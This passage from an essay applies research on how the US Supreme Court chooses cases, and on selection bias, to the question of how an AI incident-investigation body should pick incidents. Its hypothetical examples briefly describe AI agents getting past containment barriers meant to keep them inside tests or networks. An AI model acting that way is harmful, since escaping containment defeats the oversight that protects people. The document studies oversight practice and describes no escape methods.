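Lane and colleagues counted a conflict as clear only if the law clerk agreed in the memo that it existed, and a petitioner's claim alone made no significant difference. The 69% figure for conflict may therefore partly measure how far justices follow their clerks. The data are also more than thirty years old, because researchers depend on the private papers of Justice Harry Blackmun, who kept records of the secret discuss lists and gave them to the Library of Congress.

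Black and Boyd (2013), in *Selecting the Select Few*, used a random sample from the same papers to study both stages of selection together. They classified each cue, a feature that hints at whether a case deserves review, by how easy it is to spot and how much it reveals. They found that cues carry different weight at the two stages.

According to Lane and colleagues, the justices rely on features they can see at once when they compile the discuss list. A published dissent in the court below helps a petition, but it hurts if that court did not publish its decision or if the trial and appeal courts both ruled for the same side. Once only about ten petitions a week remain, the justices have time to check whether a claimed conflict is real, and these cues matter much less. Conflict, the Solicitor General's involvement and the number of amicus briefs then matter more.

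So a petition that lacks the quick cues may never get the careful reading that would have shown its merits. For an investigating body, this makes the first screening at least as important as the final choice, although its board will spend its time on the final choice.

### What the Court treats as important

Between a third and a half of the Supreme Court's docket consists of cases it took because they were "important", with no conflict to resolve. To find out what "important" means in practice, Narechania set aside the cases the Court had taken to resolve conflicts, which left 7,169 from the 1925 to 2018 terms. The Supreme Court Database recorded no stated reason for the grant in 4,319 of these.

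He then searched the opinions for paragraphs containing the word "certiorari", where the Court usually explains how it came to hear the case. For each of 136 legal terms, he counted the cases in which the term appeared in such a paragraph and measured how close it was to words such as "important" and "question". A term that scores well on both measures probably describes something the justices cared about when choosing cases.

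Over the whole period, the leading terms were "statute", "state" and "constitution". These are not very informative, but the changes over time are more so. Bankruptcy cases rose after the Great Depression, and sentencing cases rose after Congress introduced sentencing guidelines. The largest shift was towards cases about criminal confessions, and it came when Earl Warren, who had spent 22 years in law enforcement, became Chief Justice.

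Narechania also calculated how much the scores shifted from one term to the next. Up to 1988, the average shift was 0.174 when the Court's membership stayed the same and 0.126 when it changed. From 1989, after Congress had removed most of the compulsory cases, the averages were 0.178 and 0.206. New justices therefore coincided with larger shifts in the docket only once the Court had almost complete freedom to choose its cases. Narechania warns that the cause might be public scrutiny during confirmations rather than the new justices' own interests.

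If his first explanation is right, "importance" means whatever the people choosing the cases find important. An AI investigating body that promised to take "significant" incidents without defining the word could expect its docket to change with its leadership.

### The argument for publishing reasons

The Court already gives some reason for taking a case in more than half its opinions, but usually in a single sentence. Narechania's example is *Allen v. Cooper*, a 2020 case about whether people could sue a state for infringing copyright. Lower courts had not disagreed on the question, and earlier decisions had all but settled it. The Court said it took the case because a lower court had held a federal statute invalid. Yet it has refused other cases of that kind, and Narechania points out that outsiders cannot tell why.

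He wants the Court to explain each grant more fully and compare it with earlier grants, so that a body of precedent builds up. These explanations would make it harder for justices to choose cases for political ends. They would also help litigants judge whether a petition was worth the expense, and help Congress understand what it would be changing if it altered the Court's powers.

Defenders of silence answer that it lets the Court avoid politically dangerous cases and so protect its public standing. Narechania replies that observers increasingly notice the avoidance anyway. A more practical objection is that the Court could not write reasons for thousands of denials, which is why Kathryn Watts has proposed disclosing the votes instead. Hartnett doubts that the justices will agree to either reform. Published votes would expose "defensive denials", in which a justice votes against hearing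 a case for fear of being outvoted when it is decided.

Narechania's proposal covers only the cases the Court takes. This is a weakness, as his own study shows: the Court hardly ever explains a denial, so he could not compare the petitions it granted with those it refused. An investigating body would have far fewer incidents to consider than the Court has petitions, so it could publish a sentence or two explaining why it turned down each serious incident, with identifying details removed where a developer had reported in confidence.

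### Choosing the question as well as the case

The Court also decides which questions in a case to answer. It may accept one question in a petition and refuse the rest, rewrite a question, or add one that neither side asked. Benjamin Johnson argues in *The Origins of Supreme Court Question Selection* (2022) that this practice conflicts with the Court's legal authority.

Hartnett explains that if the Court reviews only a difficult issue that the lower court got right, it may uphold a judgment that is wrong because of a simple mistake on another issue. In *Cruz v. Arizona*, a prisoner asked whether the state had to apply an earlier Supreme Court decision to his case. The justices agreed to consider only whether the Arizona ruling rested on state law alone, which would have prevented them from reviewing it. They ruled 5–4 that it did not, and sent the case back without answering the prisoner's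 question.

*The Active Vices* (Johnson, 2023) argues that the Court's discretion lets justices start political fights, whereas the legal scholar Alexander Bickel had defended it in 1961 because it let them stay out of such fights. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 case on political spending, the Court told the parties to argue whether it should overrule two of its own precedents, although the group bringing the case had earlier dropped that argument.

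Johnson compared cases in which the Court had added or removed questions with cases it took as presented. The altered cases attracted more amicus briefs and were significantly more likely to end in a five-to-four split, especially when the Court had added a constitutional question. The differences remained after he controlled for signs that a case was divisive from the start. Such controls are never complete, so some of the differences may still come from the kind of case in which justices change the questions, rather than from the change itself.

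The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Anyone who knew only that an independent investigation had taken place could easily assume it had cleared those safeguards. An oversight body should therefore state in its published docket which question it is investigating in each case, and any obvious question it has left out.

### What the rule of four does

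The U.S. Supreme Court needs only four votes to hear a case but five to decide it, so a minority of the justices can put an issue before the whole Court. They may not want to, since the majority could then rule against them.

*Case Selection and Supreme Court Pivots* (Sasso and Judd, 2020) models this choice mathematically. It places the justices on a line by the legal rule each prefers, such as how much force the police may use. A justice's loss from a rule is the square of the distance between that rule and the one the justice prefers, and hearing a case adds a fixed loss. Each justice compares the present rule with the one the Court would adopt after a hearing.

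If hearing a case would move the rule to the right, the four votes needed to hear it must come from the four justices furthest to the right. The decision therefore depends on the least eager of them, the fourth from the right, whom Sasso and Judd call a "hearing pivot". For cases that would move the rule to the left, the pivot is the fourth justice from the left.

In an invented example, the present rule is at 0 and the Court would move it to 1. The pivot's loss is the squared distance between the rule and the one the pivot prefers, plus 5 if the Court hears the case. A pivot who prefers a rule at 2 loses 2² = 4 if the Court refuses the case and 1² + 5 = 6 if it hears it, so the pivot votes no. A new pivot who prefers a rule at 4 loses 4² = 16 if the Court refuses the case and 3² + 5 = 14 if it hears it, so the new pivot votes yes. The Court now hears a case it would have refused, although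 the ruling is the same.

The example holds the ruling fixed. In the full model a new pivot can also shift the ruling, but never by enough to reverse the result. A Court with more extreme pivots takes cases in which the existing rule is more moderate, and it decides them by narrower majorities. Justices in the model never vote to hear a case they expect to lose, which is the reasoning behind a defensive denial.

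Sasso and Judd assume that justices know what a hearing would produce and care about little except policy. The evidence for the second assumption is mixed. Lane and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that the Court favoured petitions against rulings its middle justice would dislike. Their study did not directly test the model, which depends on the pivots rather than the middle justice.

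Sasso and Judd also mention an earlier model by Lax (2003), in which the rule of four can make lower courts more obedient to Supreme Court decisions. A plausible reason is that it then takes only four justices, instead of a majority, to take up a case in which a lower court departed from those decisions.

### How far the comparison with an investigator holds

The Supreme Court receives its cases from people who want a hearing, and their opponents have reason to point out flaws in the petition. Lower courts have usually established the facts. An AI investigator often hears first from the developer, which may not want further investigation, and no opposing party corrects its account. The particular cues that work for the Court therefore don't carry over to AI incidents. For example, nobody would have filed a brief about the bookkeeping fault that cost 6,000 firms €40 each.

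The two-stage pattern is more likely to carry over, because it arises when a few people have to screen many cases. For AI incidents, the quick cues would probably be press coverage, a famous company's name and visible harm. A body could offset the influence of these cues by having a staff member argue for a sample of the reports rejected in the first sift. It could also make a short preliminary inquiry before committing to a full investigation, since it will know far less about an incident at the outset than the justices know about a petition.

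Courts and investigators also answer different questions. Grove (2026), in *Certiorari—Necessary, but Legitimate?*, describes how control of its docket moved the Supreme Court from resolving disputes to declaring what the law is. An unusual case can serve that purpose, because the Court's reading of a statute applies to everyone, whether or not the parties were typical. An investigator looks for causes, and the cause of one model's failure may not be present in another model.

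Conflict between lower courts has only a loose counterpart in AI incidents. Two developers might explain similar failures differently, or a safeguard might work at one company and fail at another. It would be sensible to investigate such differences, but the evidence from courts cannot show this, because the Court takes up conflicts to keep the law uniform.

The warning about choosing questions matters more for an investigator than for a court. A court that takes a narrow legal question can still answer it, but an investigator who fixes the question before knowing the cause may rule out the right answer. Investigators should therefore be free to widen the inquiry as evidence comes in.

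Because lower courts must follow the Supreme Court, one decision can change the law for millions of people. Investigators can usually only make recommendations, which change practice only if they persuade developers or regulators. Lax's result therefore does not apply to investigators, since it requires subordinate courts whose rulings the justices can overturn. A regulator that can restrict a model's sale, such as the EU AI Office, comes closer to having that kind of power over developers than a research institute does.

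The rule of four would make sense only for a board with several members. If some came from industry and others from government or consumer groups, a threshold below a majority would stop the largest faction from blocking investigations of awkward incidents. Sasso and Judd's predictions about extreme pivots would apply only if members cared what the investigations found, and a board of engineers with no stake in the findings might not. Narechania's finding about changes of membership does not depend on petitions or binding rulings, so it is a reasonable warning for any body that chooses cases under a vague standard.

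Finally, the Court has to wait for a petition, though justices sometimes hint in separate opinions at the cases they would like to see. It can also turn an issue down and wait for lower courts to develop it. Waiting is riskier for an investigator, because evidence may disappear, but an investigator doesn't have to wait for a request. It can search public posts, question developers about near misses, or check whether a fault found in one company's product also affects other companies that use the same tool. Research on how the Court chooses among petitions offers little guidance on how to divide staff between looking for such cases and examining those already in the pool.

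## What chosen cases reveal about the rest

Over the twentieth century, the US Supreme Court reversed about 60% of the rulings it reviewed. The federal courts of appeals, one level down, reversed about 30% in their published decisions. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, consider two explanations. The more likely one is that Supreme Court justices, who can choose their cases, pick rulings they want to overturn, while appeals judges hear many routine cases. The other is that the justices are more willing to overturn a ruling.

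Recent figures show a wider gap. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally, lists 59 cases that the Supreme Court took by certiorari and decided with a full opinion in the term that began in October 2024. The Court reversed 31 of the rulings and vacated (set aside) another 13, or 75% in all. In the year to September 2025, the reversal rate in the courts of appeals was 7.9%, according to the federal judiciary's website (U.S. Courts, 2025).

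The older figure of 30% also came from a selected set, because it covered only published decisions. A second table from U.S. Courts (2025) shows that the courts of appeals now do not publish 85.9% of their decisions on the merits. Publication may therefore explain much of the difference between 30% and 7.9%, although the two figures also cover different periods, and partial reversals count as affirmances in the newer one.

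Someone who read only the Supreme Court's opinions could easily conclude that lower courts get the law wrong most of the time. That would be true of the 59 cases but not of the tens of thousands of others. This error, treating chosen cases as typical of the pool, is called selection bias.

### Why more cases do not cure it

Small-sample error is a different problem. A fair coin may land heads seven times in ten, but over thousands of tosses the share of heads will be close to half. The 59 opinions are also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, the 75% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

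A longer record reduces that margin to about 2.5 points. According to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2024-2025* (2025), the Court has decided 1,250 cases since 2007 and reversed the lower court in 891 of them, or 71%. But the larger sample only gives a more exact reversal rate for the kind of ruling the justices choose to hear. It doesn't help estimate the rate for lower-court rulings in general, because the justices chose the additional cases in much the same way.

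Careful researchers make this mistake too. In October 2023 Ethan Leib, a law professor, and Nora Donnelly, a law student, argued in the *New York Times* that the Court was less political than people thought. They examined 87 cases about the meaning of statutes, and only 10 split the justices along the expected ideological lines. Vladeck (2023), in *Bonus 48*, accepted their count but objected that they had ignored how the justices choose their cases.

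The objection does not establish which way the choice of cases distorts the picture. Data from Johnson (2023) suggest that the justices look more polarised in the cases they choose for full argument than on the "shadow docket", where the Court issues orders without it. If so, the argued cases may exaggerate the divisions on the Court. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) warns only that argued cases are "not fully emblematic" of the Court's wider decision-making, and outsiders can often say no more than that about a chosen docket.

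### Which disputes go to trial

Most of the selection happens before the justices see a case. Kastellec and Lax list four steps: the parties fail to settle, the loser pays for an appeal, the parties again fail to settle, and the loser pays for a petition. Each step can filter the cases in a different way.

The best-known account of the first step is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1982). In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee explain its logic and review four decades of attempts to test it.

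The model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. Beyond a certain point on the line the plaintiff wins, and before it the defendant wins. Both sides know where that point is, but each can only estimate where their own dispute lies. From that estimate, each side works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if:

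plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages at stake

If the gap between the two sides' estimates is smaller than their combined costs, some settlement would leave both better off, and the model assumes they find it.

Suppose a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than settling, and the damages at stake are $100,000. They will go to trial if the plaintiff rates its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. The plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly at the legal standard, which implies a 50% chance. The defendant places it one standard deviation lower, which implies a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.

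If both estimates move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the two sides still disagree about the facts as much as before, but the plaintiff now puts the chance of a plaintiff win at about 2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle.

Clear cases therefore tend to settle, leaving the close ones for trial. If both sides could predict trials almost perfectly and had the same amount at stake, only the very closest cases would go to trial. Plaintiffs would win about half of them, whether the law favored plaintiffs or defendants. Priest and Klein inferred that we can learn nothing about the law or the quality of the claims from the win rate at trial.

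Klerman and Lee conclude that cases that go to trial are still best understood as a non-random sample of disputes. There is much less support for the prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials. It holds only as the parties' errors in predicting outcomes approach zero, when almost every case would settle, but only about two thirds of American cases do. Win rates can still be informative. Siegelman and Donohue, studying employment discrimination, expected people to bring weaker claims in recessions, when it is harder to find another job. Plaintiffs did win less often at trial in those years, so selection had not hidden the change.

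Studies that compare tried and settled cases show that selection can bias the picture in either direction. In one study, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including claims that had settled. Only 10% of claims went to trial when the doctor had made an error, compared with 23% when there had been no error. The tried cases therefore made doctors look more careful than they were. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions, after judges began taking jury verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones.

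Selection may sometimes introduce little bias. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used confidential closing statements from lawyers in New York and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment. They add that models with selection bias can also be made to fit these data. Likewise, an observer of AI investigations cannot tell, just from knowing that a body chose its docket, whether the docket makes developers look better or worse than they are.

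### A simulation with known answers

Researchers can measure selection bias only if they know the truth about the cases nobody chose. Kastellec and Lax solved this problem by building a pool of cases and setting the truth about them themselves.

The researchers started with a random sample of 1,261 published appeals decisions from 1960 to 1990 on whether a police search was lawful. They combined ten copies of the sample into a pool of 12,610 cases, so that a docket of 300 would be a small share of the pool, as the Supreme Court's docket is of the cases it could hear. Each case had codes for facts such as whether the police had searched a home and whether they had a warrant.

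Next they gave each fact a "true" weight, which measures how strongly it pushes the Supreme Court towards upholding a search. They took most of the weights from an earlier analysis of the Court's decisions. The weights did not have to be correct, because the aim was to see whether a researcher who saw only chosen cases could recover them. Adding up the weights for a case gives a score *s*, and the chance that the Court upholds the search is

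1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

Every case starts with a score of 1.97. Searching a home subtracts 2.77 and having a warrant adds 1.73. A home search with no warrant and no other relevant fact therefore scores −0.80, which gives a 31% chance of being upheld. A warrant raises the score to 0.93 and the chance to 72%.

The computer then randomly drew an outcome for every case, based on that case's probability of each outcome. The Court upheld about 75% of the searches (the conservative outcome) and rejected the rest (the liberal outcome). Every case in the pool now had a known right answer, including those the Court would never hear.

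Finally, Kastellec and Lax drew dockets of 300 cases. About 40% of each docket (120 cases) followed a selection strategy and the rest were random. They compared seven such strategies with a wholly random docket:

- "Close" cases had a chance of being upheld between 45% and 55%.
- "Anomalous" cases had facts that pointed strongly one way and an outcome that went the other. For example, the Court rejected a search whose facts gave it at least an 87% chance of being upheld.
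- Four narrower strategies took only the liberal or only the conservative cases of each kind.
- The last strategy favoured home searches that the Court had upheld although no exception to the warrant requirement applied.

They ran each strategy 1,000 times. In every run they estimated the weights from the 300 chosen cases, as a researcher would, and used those weights to predict the outcomes of the cases outside the docket.

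| How the strategic part of the docket was chosen | Unheard cases predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| At random | About 19% |
| Close cases | About 18% |
| Anomalous cases | About 30% |
| Anomalous liberal cases | About 53% |
| No docket: always guess that the Court upholds the search | About 25% |

Even with a random docket, predictions were wrong in 19% of cases because the outcomes depend partly on chance. If a search has an 80% chance of being upheld, the best prediction is that the Court will uphold it, which will be wrong one time in five. Favoring close cases did not make predictions worse than this baseline. Favoring anomalous cases made them so much worse that a researcher would have done better to ignore the docket and guess the more common outcome every time, even though 60% of the docket was still random.

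A docket that works for one purpose can also mislead for another. Close cases led to good predictions, but they made the Court look about 11 percentage points too liberal. Most of this error came from the mix of cases. About half of the 120 close cases had a liberal outcome, as did a quarter of the 180 random ones, for a total of about 105 in 300, or 35%. The true share was 25%.

The estimated effects of particular facts could disappear or change sign in the selected cases. Across the whole pool, searches of homes were about 40 percentage points less likely to be upheld than other searches. When the docket favoured anomalous cases, the typical estimate was that they were 3.5 points more likely to be upheld. A researcher relying on that docket would have concluded that the Court gave homes no special protection, although in the simulation it protected them strongly.

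Kastellec and Lax call their results suggestive about the size of the problem, and they do not claim that the real Court follows any of these strategies. With AI incidents, as with court cases, a selection rule related to outcomes can badly distort conclusions about the cases left out, but the percentages in the table apply only to the Court study.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

Researchers usually report a standard error with each estimate, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples drawn in the same way. An estimate can have a small standard error and still be wrong. For the weight of a warrant, the anomalous and anomalous liberal strategies produced the smallest standard errors and the estimates furthest from the truth.

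The results were even worse for searches made during an arrest. Under those two strategies, a researcher using the usual 95% standard would have rejected the true weight in every run. With all the cases available, this happened in only about 5% of runs.

A standard error does not reflect selection bias because it measures only the variation between one sample and the next. A thousand dockets chosen by the same rule will resemble one another and can all be skewed in the same direction.

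The standard errors probably became smaller because of how they are calculated. In this kind of model, a case with an estimated chance *p* of being upheld adds to the calculated precision in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only 0.09 when *p* is 90%. Anomalous cases make the facts seem to predict the outcome poorly, so the estimated chances move towards 50%. This raises the calculated precision even though the cases have made the estimate worse.

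An investigating body could have the same experience without doing any statistics. If 40 investigations in a row find the same cause, its staff will feel sure that the cause is common, even though they may keep finding it only because they keep choosing the same kind of incident.

### A thousand AI incidents

Outside bodies have completed too few in-depth AI investigations to measure this bias directly, so this example is hypothetical. In a pool of 1,000 AI incidents, weak containment caused 300, in which an agent got past barriers intended to keep it inside a test or a network. Ambiguous instructions caused the other 700, in which an agent did damage because its task was unclear. Nobody in the example knows how many incidents each cause produced.

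Escapes are alarming and attract attention, so each containment incident has a 10% chance of investigation, while each incident with ambiguous instructions has a 1% chance. The body therefore investigates 30 containment incidents and 7 with ambiguous instructions, and finds the right cause every time. Its annual report accurately states that weak containment caused 30 of the 37 incidents it investigated, or 81%, although weak containment caused only 30% of the incidents in the pool.

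Doubling the budget would not help. With chances of 20% and 2%, the body would investigate 60 containment incidents and 14 others, so containment would still account for 81%. If the body had instead picked 37 incidents at random, about 11 would have involved containment. The containment share might have been anywhere from about 15% to 45%, but the errors would have fallen on both sides of the true figure.

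If the body knows the chances, it can correct its figures by dividing each count by the chance of investigation.

| Cause | Investigated | Chance of investigation | Estimated number in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak containment | 30 | 10% | 30 ÷ 0.10 = 300 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 7 | 1% | 7 ÷ 0.01 = 700 |

Each investigated containment incident represents 10 incidents in the pool, and each investigated incident with ambiguous instructions represents 100. With these weights, the total is 1,000 incidents and containment incidents make up 30%, which matches their share of the pool.

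The correction makes the estimate less precise. By chance, the body could easily have investigated 5 or 9 incidents with ambiguous instructions instead of 7. It would then have estimated that the pool held 500 or 900 such incidents, and that containment's share was 38% or 25%. Both are still far better estimates than 81%. But a body that publishes one report a year, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, would have too few cases for weighting to help.

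### When weighting fails

Weighting works only if the body knows how likely each kind of incident was to be investigated. Suppose it believes that incidents with ambiguous instructions had a 5% chance of investigation when the real figure was 1%. It will divide the 7 it investigated by 0.05, estimate that there were 140 such incidents, and put containment's share at 68%. If it believes the chance was 0.5%, it will estimate 1,400 incidents and a share of 18% from the same 37 investigations.

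In practice, a body does not know what caused an incident when it decides whether to investigate, so it cannot set the incident's chance of selection by its cause. It has to set that chance by something it can see at the time, such as a reported escape or the amount of press coverage, and then choose at random among the incidents that share that feature.

Supreme Court figures show why random selection is necessary. According to *The Statistics*, the Court granted 64 of the 1,369 paid petitions it considered in the October 2024 term, or 4.7%, but only 4 of the 2,652 petitions from people who could not afford the fee. If each granted case were weighted by one divided by its group's grant rate, each paid case would stand for about 21 petitions and each unpaid case for 663. But the justices chose those four unpaid cases because something set them apart, so the four are a very poor guide to the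 2,648 petitions the justices turned down.

Researchers can estimate each case's chance of being selected from its recorded features, as Lane and colleagues did when they linked amicus briefs and conflicts between courts to the chance of a grant. Such estimates would improve the weights but would still miss any unrecorded influence on the justices.

Weighting fails completely when a type of incident has no chance of being selected. If the body never takes incidents that look like ambiguous instructions, it will investigate 30 containment incidents and none of the others. With no other cases to weight, containment will appear to be the cause of every incident. The body could work out from the size of the pool that about 700 incidents remained unexplained, but not what had caused them.

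If a severity trigger is a body's only selection rule, near misses and minor incidents have no chance of investigation. Even perfect weights would not account for incidents that never reach the pool.

Kastellec and Lax suggest that researchers study a random sample of the cases the Court did not take. An AI body could do the same with modest effort. In the example, 963 incidents remain uninvestigated. If staff picked 50 of these at random and spent a day or two classifying each, they would find about 14 containment incidents, or 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Brief reviews will get some causes wrong, but they would be enough to show that containment incidents could not make up 81% of the pool.

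They also suggest starting from something other than the chosen cases. When Harvey and Friedman studied whether Congress restrains the Supreme Court, they looked at all the statutes the Court might have struck down, not only those it had ruled on. An investigating body could list every system that relies on a particular safeguard and find out in how many of them the safeguard had failed. That would also count the systems in which it worked, which no collection of incidents can show.

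### If investigators want causes, does frequency matter?

Investigators could reply that their job is to find out why something failed, and that they leave it to others to count failures. This is a good answer for much of their work. A single well-documented escape proves that such an escape can happen, however the body chose it. If a developer had claimed that its containment could not fail, that one case would refute the claim. And if the investigation finds a flaw in a tool that a dozen developers use, all of them should repair it, regardless of how many incidents it has caused.

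This bias also doesn't affect experiments on a particular model, as long as nobody generalises too far from the results. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident under varied conditions, it could see what changed that model's behaviour in that scenario, regardless of how it came to study the incident.

Chosen cases are a weaker guide to the rest when investigators look for causes by comparing the incidents on their docket. The weights in Kastellec and Lax's simulation described what influenced the Court's decisions, and a biased docket was enough to reverse the apparent effect of searching a home. An investigator who notices that most of the chosen incidents followed a rushed release could be misled in the same way, because the selection rule may have favoured incidents at companies that were in the news for a new product.

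Bias also matters when anyone uses the docket to set priorities. Suppose a regulator in the thousand-incident example can afford only one of two programmes. Better containment would prevent 80% of containment incidents, and clearer instructions would prevent 50% of the others. In the pool, the first programme would prevent 240 incidents and the second 350. The figures would be 24 and 3.5 if the regulator looked only at the docket, and containment would seem almost seven times as effective. Containment might still be the right choice if containment incidents did much more harm on average, but the regulator would need to argue this openly and estimate the harm.

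A shift in attention can create a false trend in a docket, as it can in counts of recorded incidents. Suppose the pool is identical the next year, but the body becomes more interested in incidents involving ambiguous instructions and raises their chance of investigation from 1% to 3%. It now investigates 21 of them alongside 30 containment incidents. Containment's share of the docket falls from 81% to 59%, and developers might take credit for the fall even though the pool contains as many containment incidents as before.

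The choice of cases can also distort comparisons between developers. Suppose a famous company has 100 incidents, 10 of them severe, and a group of small firms together has the same. The body investigates every severe incident, and also every other incident at the famous company because the public expects it to. It therefore investigates 100 incidents from the famous company, 10 of them severe, and 10 from the small firms, all severe. A reader could wrongly conclude that the famous company has ten times as many incidents, or that small firms' incidents are far more dangerous.

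The body might also use its chosen cases to set a standard for judging other cases. Kastellec and Lax found signs of this problem in a study by Klein and Hume, who estimated the Supreme Court's preferences from its decisions and used them to predict how it would decide a sample of appeals cases. Klein and Hume counted an appeals court as disobeying the Supreme Court when its decision differed from the prediction, which happened in 21% of cases. Oddly, in 42% of these apparent acts of disobedience, the judges had also ruled against their own political leanings.

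In the simulation, if the Supreme Court favours close cases with liberal outcomes, a researcher using this method would label perfectly obedient courts as disobedient in about 22% of cases. Many of the judges in the study may therefore have followed the law, and the estimated standard may have been wrong. A regulator that based its idea of good practice on a few chosen incidents could misjudge developers in the same way, although nobody has tested this for AI.

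A biased docket can still support a firm conclusion if the bias works against that conclusion. Kastellec and Lax recommend this reasoning where no better method is available. Suppose a body is known to favour containment incidents, yet it attributes most of the incidents it investigates to ambiguous instructions. Ambiguous instructions must then be at least as common in the pool as on the docket, and are probably more common. Outsiders can reason like this only if they know which incidents the body favours, so the body has one more reason to explain its choices in public.

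## Which case teaches the most

A random sample gives a fair picture of the pool, but a body with room for one more investigation may learn more from an incident it picks deliberately. If its aim is to learn, it should pick the incident whose investigation is likely to do most to improve decisions about all the others. An investigation's learning value depends on how many decisions it would change and how much harm each change would prevent, so it has none if nobody would act differently because of it.

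An incident can be severe, novel or difficult and still have little learning value. The misdirected ambulance in the earlier example was a severe case, but the supplier had already traced the error, so an investigation would have taught little. A novel incident may puzzle everyone but involve a system that only one company uses. A difficult incident might divide experts over whether a safeguard was good enough, but they may disagree because it was borderline, in which case misjudging it either way would do little harm.

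In *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, Callander and Clark (2017) worked out how a court should trade off these qualities. They proved theorems about an idealised court and did not test them on data from real courts.

### Learning from one case at a time

The model has a higher court, which can hear only a few cases, and lower courts, which decide the rest. Callander and Clark's running example is police searches. Each search is a point on a horizontal line, placed by its facts so that similar searches are close together. Each search also has a legal outcome, a number that measures how acceptable it was. Courts should allow evidence from the search if the number is zero or more and exclude it if the number is negative.

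Lower courts can see the facts of a search but not its legal outcome. The higher court learns the exact outcome of any case it hears and announces it as a precedent. Callander and Clark assume that outcomes follow a Brownian motion, the kind of jagged path a particle takes under random knocks. The path has a general slope, called the drift, and random ups and downs whose size depends on a variance parameter, σ². Similar cases usually have similar outcomes, but there can be exceptions nobody foresaw. If outcomes followed a straight line with a known slope, a single precedent would settle every other case.

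Suppose there are precedents at points *a* and *b*, with outcomes *A* and *B*. For an unheard case *p* between them:

expected outcome = A + (B − A) × (p − a) ÷ (b − a)

variance = σ² × (p − a) × (b − p) ÷ (b − a)

The first formula is a straight line between the two precedents. A lower court does best to follow this line, which amounts to reasoning by analogy. The court takes the nearest precedent on each side, gives more weight to the closer one and ignores all the others. The second formula gives the remaining uncertainty, which is zero at each precedent and greatest halfway between them. Beyond the last precedent, a court has only one known case to use, so it has to rely on the drift, and its uncertainty grows with distance from that case.

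In the model, a correct judgment is worth the distance between the outcome and zero, and a wrong one is worth minus that distance. Allowing an outrageous search is therefore a much worse mistake than allowing a borderline one.

### Neither the closest call nor the most novel case

The closest call and the most novel case are not necessarily the best choices for the higher court. In the closest call, the expected outcome is zero and a lower court is as likely to be wrong as right, but its errors do little harm if the outcome is almost certainly near zero. The outcome is most uncertain in the most novel case, which lies halfway between the precedents. But the uncertainty may be about whether a search was slightly or very unreasonable, and the judgment would be the same either way.

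Callander and Clark prove that, when the two precedents point to opposite judgments, the best case lies strictly between the closest call and the most novel case, unless those two coincide. They coincide only if the precedents are exactly the same distance from zero, which has a probability of zero in the model.

This result depends on how the court's decision in one case affects others. Lower courts will use that decision to decide many similar cases, and nearly all the benefit comes from those.

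Suppose, for example, that a precedent at 0 has an outcome of +9, a precedent at 10 has an outcome of −1, and σ² is 4. The expected outcome at case *p* is 9 − *p*, so lower courts allow searches up to case 9 and exclude the rest. Case 9 is the closest call, and case 5 is the most novel.

At case 7.5, the expected outcome is +1.5 and the variance is 4 × 7.5 × 2.5 ÷ 10 = 7.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.7. If the higher court hears this case and finds an outcome of −2, the line from case 0 reaches zero at about case 6.1, and lower courts will begin to exclude the searches between 6.1 and 9. If it finds +4 instead, the crossing point moves to 9.5, and lower courts will begin to allow the searches between 9 and 9.5.

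The higher court has to choose before it knows what it will find, so it needs the average gain over all possible findings. At any other case, this is

2 × [s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)]

Here *m* is the current expected outcome at that other case, and *s* is the standard deviation of the revised expectation, which measures how far the hearing is likely to move the expectation. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The 2 appears because correcting a mistake turns a loss into an equal gain.

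For example, hearing case 7.5 changes the expected outcome of case 8. Case 8 is four fifths of the way from the precedent at 10 to case 7.5, so its expected outcome moves by 0.8 for every point that the outcome at 7.5 differs from what courts expected, and *s* is 0.8 × 2.74 = 2.19. With *m* = 1, the gain at case 8 is about 0.93. The total value of a hearing is the sum of its gains at every point on the line.

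| Case heard | Expected outcome | Standard deviation | Chance that lower courts now get it wrong | Gain at case 8 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most novel) | +4 | 3.2 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | +1.5 | 2.7 | 29% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 (closest call) | 0 | 1.9 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The best case is very close to 7.5. Knowing the outcome of every case on the line would be worth about 4.5 on the same scale, so hearing this one case provides more than half of the possible gain. Lower courts would probably decide it correctly without help. Callander and Clark note that real courts often hear cases with fairly predictable results, which has puzzled observers, and suggest that the benefit to neighbouring cases may explain why.

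These totals assume that all cases on the line are equally common. If cases below 5 were more than about seven times as common as cases above 5, hearing case 5 would be worth more than hearing case 7.5. An investigating body would therefore need to know roughly how many systems resemble each incident before using such a calculation.

### Well-understood areas and new ones

When both neighbouring precedents point to the same judgment, hearing a case between them will usually change nothing, because it will probably be decided the same way. But if it is decided the other way, lower courts have to recognise an exception in the middle of an area they thought they understood. Callander and Clark find that the best case to hear in such an area again lies between the most novel one and the one where an error is most likely.

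When the court moves beyond its last precedent, it should move a long way. If the last known search was acceptable, the court should choose a case in which the search was so much more intrusive that it expects to exclude the evidence. Lower courts can then work out roughly where the boundary lies, because they have a precedent on each side of it.

*A Quest for Knowledge*, by Carnehl and Schneider (2021), uses the same kind of jagged path to study which questions scientists should pursue. They also find that a discovery is most beneficial at an intermediate distance from what people already know. A discovery very close to that knowledge improves few other answers, and one very far away leaves the answers in between imprecise.

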